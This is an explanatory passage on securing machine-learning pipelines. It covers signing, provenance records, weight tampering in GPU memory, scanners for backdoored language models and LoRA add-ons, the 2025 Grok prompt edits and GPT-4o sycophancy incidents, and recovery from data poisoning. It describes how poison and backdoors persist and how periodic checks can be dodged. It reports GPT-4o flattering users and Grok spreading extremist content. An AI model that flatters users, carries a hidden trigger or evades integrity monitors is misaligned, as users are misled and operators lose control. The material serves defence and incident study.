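These attacks all involved ordinary software, but a model pipeline could fail in the same way. If one nightly job at the marketplace trains, tests and signs the classifier, an intruder who edits that job can get a valid signature on any weights. Credential theft is a more direct concern, because an infected package installed in a training pipeline may steal the pipeline's credentials for the registry.

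The main remedy is to separate signing from training. The training job can add new weights to the registry but has no access to the signing key. A separate service holds the key and must itself confirm that the test program and a person have both approved a model's exact hash before signing it. The key can stay in a hardware device, which *model-signing 1.1.1*, the OMS software, supports.

Having a person approve retraining every night takes staff time. The marketplace could automatically approve routine retraining when its code and settings have not changed, and require a person only when they have. The intruder in the AsyncAPI attack changed the code, so requiring a second person to approve changes to any branch that can publish might have stopped it. Automatic approval would not stop poisoned reports, because they change neither the code nor the settings.

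Monitoring the public log helps less here than it does against a stolen key, because the signatures come from the expected identity. The only clue may be an odd release time or an unplanned version.

### A poisoned model with a valid signature

A signature, like a hash, contains no information about how a model behaves, so a developer who does not know the training data was poisoned will sign the resulting model. This matters most when a customer builds on another company's model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program.

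Signed records of how a developer made a model can help. *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, from CoSAI, an industry coalition whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, sets out three levels. At the first, the publisher signs the model. At the second, linked signatures connect the model to the models and other components it came from. At the third, signed statements in a standard form let software check automatically whether a model meets the operator's rules.

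For the marketplace, the signed record for one night's classifier could contain:

- the hash of the new weights;
- the hash of the model that training started from;
- the hash of the prepared dataset, and of each batch of reports in it;
- the version of the training code and the settings;
- the scores on the trusted test set, with the name of the person who approved the release.

The hash of the starting model links each record to the previous one, forming a chain back to the first version or to an outside supplier. If the company discovers in June that a group of accounts filed false reports on 3 March, it can search the records for that day's batch and find every version that trained on it. It must then follow the chain forward, because a later version that started from affected weights may also be affected, even if its own training data was clean.

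The records do not show whether the data was poisoned, however, and they are only as reliable as the program that writes them. A hijacked training job could use one dataset and record the hash of another. The storage system could reduce this risk by independently logging which files the job read. The operator could also catch a false record by repeating the training and comparing the results, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model, and small differences in calculation can make two untampered runs produce different weights.

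OMS only partly supports such records. A signer can include datasets in the manifest, so that one signature covers the model and its data. The format also has a place for extra information, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources, model version and hardware as future additions. *Sentry* (2025) addresses signing datasets as well as models, arguing that attackers can reach either at different stages, so operators need to verify both at every step.

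### Weights that change after the check

When a server starts, it copies the weights from disk into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that perform the model's calculations. Software normally checks the signature against the files on disk. If something later changes the copy in memory, the files still match their signature even though the model gives different answers.

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research on this problem, done in partnership with NVIDIA (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's description of an "integrity gap" between the verified files and the model that is actually running. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) traces the risk to the many layers beneath a model, including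 the operating system, the firmware (software built into hardware) and the small processors that manage the machine. An attacker who controls any one of these layers may be able to alter the model, and the host machine's software is the easiest target.

The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it. The researchers used NVIDIA equipment but found that the problem also affects other hardware.

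Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection for this kind of infrastructure, but two independent hardware security experts endorsed its findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The attack also requires so much control over the machine that an intruder who had it could do plenty of other damage. In practice, an operator needs to know whether its memory-access protections are switched on.

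Earlier research showed a cruder way to change weights in memory. In 2025, as University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* recounts, a team found that flipping a single bit in GPU memory could severely damage a model. A computer stores a weight roughly as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, and the flipped bit was in the exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 multiplies it by 2¹⁶:

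0.5 × 65,536 = 32,768.

One weight of that size can dominate a calculation. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports accuracy falling from 80 to 0.1 percent. An operator would notice such a collapse quickly, unlike the targeted changes in Eclypsium's demonstrations. The remedy is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a flipped one. Some newer NVIDIA chips, such as the H100, have it built in. Error-correcting memory doesn't protect against an intruder who writes new weights through the normal route, because it treats them as correct data.

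An operator can detect changes to the weights in memory by hashing them at intervals and comparing the hashes with reference values from a trusted machine. The reference values have to come from a loaded copy, because the software may rearrange or round the weights as it loads them. One Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalogue is 131 gigabytes, so a full check at one gigabyte a second would take more than two minutes.

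The operator could instead divide the weights into 1,000 blocks and check ten at random every minute. If an intruder has changed one block, each round has a 1 percent chance of including it, and the chance of finding it within *n* minutes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Checking blocks at random has about a 45 percent chance of finding a particular altered block within an hour and a 95 percent chance within five hours. Checking them in a fixed order would cover all of them in 100 minutes, but an intruder who knew the order could restore each block just before it was checked. Neither method is reliable if the checking program runs on a machine the intruder fully controls, since the intruder can make it report the expected hashes.

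Security companies are also developing monitors to detect changes to model weights as they happen. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a test at Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring, in which a malicious software module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. Tools that monitor only the main processor miss this kind of attack. Stealthium's sensor traces each program that runs on the GPU back to the code that started it, but the company is still researching how to detect the weight changes themselves.

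**Hardware-backed checks** are meant to avoid relying on the machine's own software. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* divides this method, called remote attestation, into three parts. The manufacturer certifies each device's identity before shipping it. The device then produces signed statements about its condition, such as hashes of the firmware it started with. A separate verifier compares these statements with a policy to determine what the device may do. For the marketplace, the verifier could release the key that decrypts the weights only to a server that passes. Tampered firmware would produce a different hash, so the server would not receive the key.

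A start-up check like this can miss later changes. An operator therefore also needs memory protections that stop other parts of the machine from writing to the weights, and fresh statements from the device while the model runs. Products that do all this for models are at an early stage. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips.

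### Scanning for backdoors without a clean copy

An operator who suspects a backdoor in the approved version of a model has no clean version to compare it with, so they have to look for signs of the backdoor in the model itself. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for three such signs in language models. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

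The first is how the model reacts to a trigger. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw attention mostly to themselves, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

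where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 99 percent and the other seven share the rest, it falls to about 0.1 bits. A request for a poem normally leaves the model with many possible openings, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence removes that variety.

The second signal comes from memorised training data. Language models can often reproduce parts of the text they trained on, and Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce their poisoned examples. When the researchers prompted a model with the special markers that structure a chat, it often produced fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.

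Third, a fragment or misspelling of the trigger often activates the backdoor too, and in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. The scanner therefore only has to find something close to the trigger.

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model and picks out short passages that might contain a trigger. It then scores each passage on the three signals and returns a ranked list. It runs the model without training it further, so it needs less compute.

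Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, both clean and with backdoors that the researchers had planted using several kinds of fine-tuning. The announcement describes the scanner as effective with a "low false-positive rate" but gives no figures for detection or false alarms, so an operator cannot judge how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. If a company scans 1,000 models, of which one has a backdoor, a scanner with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about ten clean models along with the bad one. At 0.1 percent, it would flag about one clean model.

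Microsoft lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the weights, so a customer who can reach a model only through the developer's online service cannot use it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many ways is harder to find, although Microsoft reports promising early results. The scanner can also miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

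The scanner has little to find when poison uses no trigger, as in the version of Phantom Transfer that gave models an open preference for a person or country. It also wouldn't help with the marketplace's classifier unless the company had built the classifier on a GPT-like language model.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published in November, concerns models that someone has modified with a small add-on file. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. If *W* is a table of original weights, the modified model uses

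*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, *B* and *A* with an inner width of 16 have 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1 percent as many. People can therefore share and swap LoRA files easily, and one base model may have many add-ons from different authors. The signature on the base model does not cover them, so it remains valid when a customer adds a backdoored one.

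CrowdStrike developed a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The test models for Microsoft's scanner also included some with backdoors planted using LoRA. Because CrowdStrike sells security products, an operator should want an independent test of its method before relying on it. Any scanner should examine the base model and the add-on together, because the add-on has an effect only in combination with the base model's weights. The operator can then sign the combination that passed, so that replacing the add-on later would cause the signature check to fail.

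## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: two live changes that were reversed

A signature on a model's weights does not cover the instructions the model receives while running. A chatbot's operator usually puts a fixed text, the system prompt, before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anyone who can edit that text can change the chatbot's answers for all users at once, without altering the weights or the training data.

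In May 2025 someone made an unauthorised edit of this kind to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an approved update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. Both companies went back to an earlier version.

### An edit at 3:15 in the morning

On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, first documented the pattern. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI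 ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI then posted an explanation, which VentureBeat quotes in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and this edit had bypassed it. xAI restored the previous prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

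xAI did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the edit got past review. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot can produce such an answer without any access to the company's records. The altered text would have been useful, because on 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told the model to distrust mainstream accounts. Without the text, outsiders could not test that explanation.

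A similar change had gone live in February. Users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working because users could read the prompt. But users can only find a bad instruction after it goes live, and three months later someone could still change the prompt without approval.

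Restoring a prompt may also not restore the old behaviour if something else has changed. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt was the same. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way, though the tests could not show the cause.

### Whether the promised measures worked

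Less than eight weeks after the May edit, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code that the bot relied on added a set of old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. Staff noticed the problem the next morning and tested the instructions to find which were responsible. One was to match the tone of the post being answered, so the bot echoed extremist users. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

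xAI's public record of Grok's prompts was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that one of the instructions xAI blamed had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Some later fixes did appear on GitHub, including an instruction not to trust the web on questions about the model's own identity (Willison, 2025, *15th July 2025*).

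Outside assessments of xAI's record since then conflict. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing the full text of its prompts. In 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. Even a regularly updated repository does not prove that the published prompts match the ones in use.

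The new review checks are harder to judge. xAI has not attributed Grok's later failures to an employee bypassing review, which is weak evidence that the checks work. The July update defeated the purpose of prompt review in a different way, because the extra instructions came from other code.

Round-the-clock monitoring did not prevent a 16-hour incident in July 2025. In August 2026, Grok repeated inflammatory text from user profiles, including false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes this as prompt injection, in which outsiders write text that a model treats as instructions. Controls on what staff can change would not stop prompt injection.

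Days later, users reported nonsensical answers while xAI said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). A service can run normally by technical measures and still give useless answers, so monitoring has to examine the answers themselves.

Reporters have used Grok's published prompts to study authorised changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how they asked Grok 41 political questions using its old prompts. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. The article links the praise of Hitler to an approved instruction to be "politically incorrect", whereas xAI blamed the old code. Both may have contributed. On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers. A review process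 that can stop an employee acting alone cannot stop a change that the company's leaders want.

### Change control

Change control is a set of rules and technical limits on how people alter a live system. Its most basic rule is that no one approves their own change. In the online marketplace, an engineer who wants to raise the fraud classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 would submit the new setting with a reason, and a colleague would approve or reject it.

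When the change is to a prompt, the colleague also needs to test it. Tech Policy Press argues that system prompts give only weak guarantees of behaviour, because the same instruction can have different effects across tasks and models. For example, an instruction to match the tone of a post may seem harmless, but it can lead the bot to echo an extremist's tone when replying to one.

xAI had a review rule in May, but someone could still change the live prompt without following it. The live system should therefore accept only reviewed versions. Employees would have no permission to edit the live prompt directly. Only a release program could do so, and it would first check that a second person had approved that exact text. Changes to the release program would need the same approval, or an administrator could simply remove the check.

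A separate program can then compare the running version with the one the operator approved. If it compared hashes every minute, it would detect an edit made at 3:15 by 3:16 and could restore the approved version automatically.

The July incident shows that this comparison must cover everything the model receives. A hash of the prompt file could have matched the approved hash all night while other code added the old instructions. The full input changes with the user's message, so the program could send a standard test message and compare the complete input with an approved copy.

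Operators also need a way to act quickly in an emergency. They can return to a previously approved version without a new review, but a second person, who can be on call, should still review any newly written fix.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The GPT-4o update was a planned release, not an attack. OpenAI tested it and then rolled it out over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

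OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

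An invented example shows how a new signal can reverse the model's preference. Suppose the total score is

(1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user rating,

where *w* is the weight given to user ratings.

| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

When *w* is above one third, training favours flattery, even though every user has rated honestly. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

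Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made this research part of the release process.

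The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who got the update seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

OpenAI's expert testers gave the only warning. Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

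The company monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception block a release, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

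The case shows that user ratings can change a model's behaviour even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. It leaves open whether a small group could do so on purpose, because OpenAI has not said how many ratings it used or how much one user could influence the result. Limiting each user's influence would not correct a mild preference for flattery shared by many honest users, so the operator also has to limit the total weight of the ratings and test the model against a standard that does not depend on them.

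### What a quick rollback needs

OpenAI could return to the previous model because it had kept a copy. Changing the prompt was a faster temporary fix because a prompt is only a short text. Replacing a model is slower because many servers must load large files while the service keeps running. OpenAI says the rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. An operator can switch faster by keeping the old version loaded on spare servers during a release, but it has to pay for the extra hardware.

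The old model also needs compatible prompts and software. If the marketplace's new classifier reads photographs in a new format, the old one may not be able to process them. The same threshold of 0.80 may also hide far more listings with one model than with another. If instructions written to curb a flattering model stay in place after a rollback, they might make the older model unnecessarily blunt. The registry should therefore store the weights, prompt, settings and software version together as one release, and the operator should practise restoring all of them.

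Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a bad version affects. The marketplace could send 5 percent of its listings to the new classifier for a day, then 25 percent, then all of them. It should decide beforehand what result will send it back to the old version. Suppose it receives 10,000 listings a day, so the new classifier handles 500 on the first day. If the old classifier hides 2 percent of listings, the new one should hide about

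500 × 0.02 = 10.

The marketplace could set the system to return to the old version if the new one hides 20 or more listings in a day. By chance alone, this would happen about one day in 300. If the new classifier were wrongly hiding 5 percent of listings, or about 25 a day, the rule would trigger on most days.

This rule would miss a change that affected only one seller. OpenAI's A/B test was also a small first release, but it did not reveal the problem because the company had no suitable measure. A longer first stage would have exposed fewer people to the flattery, but OpenAI might still have read their approval as a reason to continue. Rollback triggers should therefore include complaints, testers' concerns, and measures that were not used to train the model.

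After a rollback, the operator should exclude or give less weight to users' ratings of the bad version's answers, so that those ratings do not distort the next update. It should also keep private copies of any harmful replies it deletes from public view, because investigators may need them to work out what changed.

### How long each change lasted

| Change | Time live | Who noticed | How the company reversed it |
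|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Not disclosed | Users who read the prompt | Removed the instruction |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | Hours; xAI gave no end time | Users and a journalist | Restored the earlier prompt |
| Grok, 7–8 July 2025 | 16 hours | Staff, according to xAI, while the posts were public | Disabled the bot and removed the old code |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Up to about five days | Some testers before release, then users and staff | Changed the prompt, then restored the earlier model |

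The May edit was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about dogs and baseball. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to recognise, since each answer could seem just friendly and many users liked it. Whether a change was authorised made little difference to how quickly people noticed it, but it did affect what could have prevented the problem. Strict change control could have blocked the unauthorised May edit, whereas OpenAI's update had already passed the company's approval process and needed better tests.

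Both companies knew when the faulty version had gone live, so they could easily tell which version to restore. Choosing that version is much harder when an operator does not know when poisoned data first entered training.

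## Recovering a poisoned model: finding the last clean version

Suppose the online marketplace retrains its fraud classifier every night, starting from the previous night's weights. On night 40, an attacker starts posting 30 harmless listings a night that all contain an odd phrase. Nobody reports them, so they count as honest, and the classifier gradually learns to pass any listing with that phrase. On night 55, just after training, the company traces a buyer's complaint to the phrase. Every version since night 40 has trained on the attacker's listings, so the newest clean version is from night 39. If the registry keeps only the last ten versions, it has only poisoned ones, from nights 46 to 55.

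### How long to keep versions and data

If poison first enters on night *p* and the company discovers it on night *d*, the newest clean version is from night *p* − 1. A registry that keeps the last *K* versions still has it if

*K* ≥ *d* − *p* + 2.

In the example, that is 55 − 40 + 2 = 17 versions, from night 39 to night 55. Even 17 leaves no margin, because one more night of training would push out the version from night 39. The company therefore has to keep versions for longer than the delay before discovery, leaving time to notice the problem and switch off automatic deletion.

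The marketplace can't know in advance how long poisoning will go unnoticed, since a backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses the trigger. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping versioned copies of both models and training data but does not say for how long. To limit storage costs, the marketplace could keep every version for 30 nights and then one a week for the rest of a year, or 78 versions instead of 365. For a 131-gigabyte language model, that would take about 10 terabytes instead of 48. If the marketplace discovered the poison on night 100, its newest clean version would be from night 35, and it would lose only four more nights of learning than if it had kept every version. Keeping a few versions indefinitely would help with backdoors that stay hidden for years.

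The data has to go back at least as far as the version the company restores. To relearn what happened after night 39, the marketplace needs the listings and reports from night 40 on. If no clean version survives, it needs all the data since the first version, so it can retrain from scratch.

### Why deleting the poison does not clean the weights

Deleting the attacker's 480 listings and continuing to train from night 55's weights would not repair the model. Suppose a very simple classifier gives each phrase a score and flags a listing as fraud when the scores add up to a positive total. The odd phrase starts at 0, and the poison pushes it to −3. After the deletion, no training example contains the phrase, so its score is still −3 on night 100. A fraudulent listing that would otherwise total 2 gets −1 and passes.

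An engineer could reset a single poisoned score by hand, but a neural network spreads what it learns over many weights, and each update depends on all the earlier ones. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), there is no efficient way to measure what one example contributed to the final weights. An operator therefore cannot return to the earlier model without a saved copy.

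Backdoors in language models survived standard safety training in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, summarised in the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Later results suggest that persistence depends on the kind of poison. Clean post-training did not remove the triggered backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied, but it removed most of the general preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. An operator shouldn't count on further training to remove either kind.

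### The steps of recovery

A recovery has seven steps, and each depends on records that the company made before the attack.

| Step | What the marketplace does | What the registry must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Stop retraining | Cancels night 56's training | Every job and model that starts from the classifier's weights |
| Preserve evidence | Copies all versions, data and logs to separate storage and switches off automatic deletion | The location and hash of each version and each night's data |
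| Date the first contamination | Finds the earliest poisoned listing | When each listing arrived and which version first trained on it |
| Restore a clean version | Puts night 39's version into service | The weights, settings and software that ran together that night |
| Close the entry point | Blocks the attacker's accounts and limits new ones | The account, program or supplier behind each item |
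| Retrain on verified data | Repeats nights 40 to 55 without the poison | The prepared data, code and settings for each night |
| Test before release | Compares the new version with night 39's | The earlier test scores and the date of each example in the trusted test set |

The first two steps are urgent because each night of training can delete an old version. The company should also keep a copy of the poisoned listings, since investigators need them to find the source. The poisoned classifier is still live, so until the company has dated the attack, it can send every listing with the odd phrase to a human reviewer or run a much older version of the classifier.

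The company can date the contamination by running the listing from the complaint through the stored versions of the model to find the first one that passes it. If it starts with the middle version and halves the range each time, 55 versions take about six tests.

This gives only the latest possible date, because a backdoor may need many poisoned examples before it works. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor but 100 did not. Suppose the marketplace's classifier needs 100 poisoned listings. At 30 a night, the backdoor first works on night 43, after 120 listings. Night 42's version would pass the test even though it had already trained on 90 poisoned listings, and ten more might be enough to make the backdoor work.

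The company must therefore also find the earliest poisoned listing and when it arrived. It should take that time from its own systems, since a seller can write any date in a listing. If the evidence is incomplete, an earlier date is safer. Suppose the attacker opened the first account on night 33. Restoring the version from night 32 would lose seven more nights of learning, but would avoid any poison from that account that investigators had missed.

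### Tracing an error back to its training data

The company in the example recognised the odd phrase. Often an operator has only a wrong answer and no idea which training examples caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built a tool for this situation. It needs the model, all its training data and the misclassified input, and it works by elimination:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's final layer would change if the model had to forget the example. The tool represents forgetting as giving every possible answer the same probability.
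2. Sort the examples into two groups that would change the model in similar ways.
3. Fine-tune the model briefly to forget one group while keeping what it learned from the rest, then check whether it still makes the error. Do the same for the other group.
4. If forgetting a group leaves the error as strong as before, or makes it stronger, treat the group as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no group can be set aside. Those left are the suspected poison.

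The tool measures the strength of the error by the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. In one test on images, the loss averaged 0.09 at first (a probability of roughly 91 percent), 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent group (98 percent) and 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned group (0.1 percent). Unlearning innocent data strengthened the attack slightly because poison then made up a larger share of the data still influencing the model.

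Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, with 1,000 errors for each. Of the examples the tool identified, 98.4 to 99.8 percent were poison, and it found 96.8 to 99.9 percent of all the poison. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one GPU. An older technique, which estimates each example's influence separately, scored below 69 percent on both measures with a small image dataset. The researchers attribute the low scores to poisoned examples working as a group, so that each one alone has little effect. On a larger image dataset, the older technique had not finished after 15 days.

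The poisoned examples that the tool missed seem to have had little effect on the attack. In one test, removing them reduced the attack's success by only 0.08 percent, compared with 1.02 percent for the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random. But one of them might be the earliest, so missing them could still throw off an estimate of when the poisoning began. An operator can use the tool to find the source of the poison and then look up everything that source ever contributed.

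Shan and colleagues also tried to evade their own tool, in one case by adding harmless examples that made clean and poisoned data harder to tell apart. Their overview says the tool's performance fell by less than 4 percent at most, but one of their tables shows the share of correct identifications falling from 99.8 to 94.1 percent. By then the attack worked only 21 percent of the time.

The tests used models trained on a fixed dataset, so they don't measure how well the tool would work on a long chain of nightly updates. The tool also looks only for the cause of the error it is given and may not find a second backdoor. The researchers warn that an attacker could craft an input that causes the tool to wrongly identify an innocent contributor as the source of the error. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and that the operator protect the provenance records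 against tampering.

Later work extends tracing to other kinds of training. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and share only their updates, so the operator has no central dataset to search. Jia and colleagues, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), developed a method to identify the devices responsible for an error and tested it on five datasets. *TraceGuard* (2026), which covers models that combine images and text, also provides evidence for searching for groups of examples. Its experiments suggest that a filter can find a group whose removal disrupts an attack, even if the filter ranks the influence of individual examples incorrectly.

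### Retraining when some poison is still hidden

Retraining from scratch removes poison only if the operator has found nearly all of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 percent of the training data and then retrained without 80 percent of the manipulated examples, but the remaining 20 percent still caused the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise warn in *Potion* that unidentified poison can put the trigger back into the new model.

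Starting from a clean old version reduces this problem, because night 39's weights were trained on none of the attacker's data, whether or not the company has a full list of it. Only the data from nights 40 to 55 can bring the poison back, so the company can screen those 16 nights strictly. It might retrain only on listings from sellers it has verified, and add the others later as it checks them.

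The company must close the entry point before it retrains, or night 56's data could include new poison. AWS recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data. After an attack, the company should compare the retrained model with night 39's, because a comparison with night 55's could make the loss of the backdoor look like a fault. The test should also include the listing from the complaint and variations on the odd phrase. If anyone added examples to the trusted test set after night 39, the company must check them.

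### SISA: training in separate parts

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA, a training method that reduces the retraining needed to delete examples later. It divides the training data into separate parts called shards and trains one model on each. The models never exchange updates, and the system combines their predictions by vote. An example can therefore affect only one model directly. SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them one at a time and saves the model before each addition. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the affected model, starting from the copy saved before that example's slice was added.

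With *S* shards and *R* slices in each, a single deletion can be up to

(*R* + 1) × *S* / 2

times faster than retraining everything. With 20 shards and 50 slices, that is 510 times. The measured savings were much smaller because the researchers deleted several examples, which fell in different shards. Eight deletions from a set of shopping records were 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs were 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both. On ImageNet, a large and varied image dataset, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, since each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about 2 points.

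SISA was designed for people who ask a company to delete their data, and Bourtoule and colleagues did not consider poisoning. Sharding stops reducing the work of retraining once there are more than about three deletions per shard, or 60 across the 20 shards here. The attacker's 480 listings, scattered at random, would almost certainly reach every shard, so the marketplace would have to retrain all 20 models.

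Bourtoule and colleagues showed that an operator who can predict which examples it will have to delete saves more time by placing them together. By the same reasoning, the marketplace could put all listings from new accounts in one shard. An attack from new accounts would then affect only one of the 20 models, and the others could outvote it. The slices resemble the company's nightly versions, each of which is a copy saved before the next night's data is added.

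*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts this design to remove a whole category from an image classifier without retraining the entire model.

### Removing poison from finished weights

Other methods, known as approximate unlearning, are meant to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. They would suit an operator that has lost its clean versions and can't afford to retrain from scratch.

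*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the computation used in the original training. The tests used an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5 percent of the data was poisoned. No method consistently matched retraining without the poisoned data.

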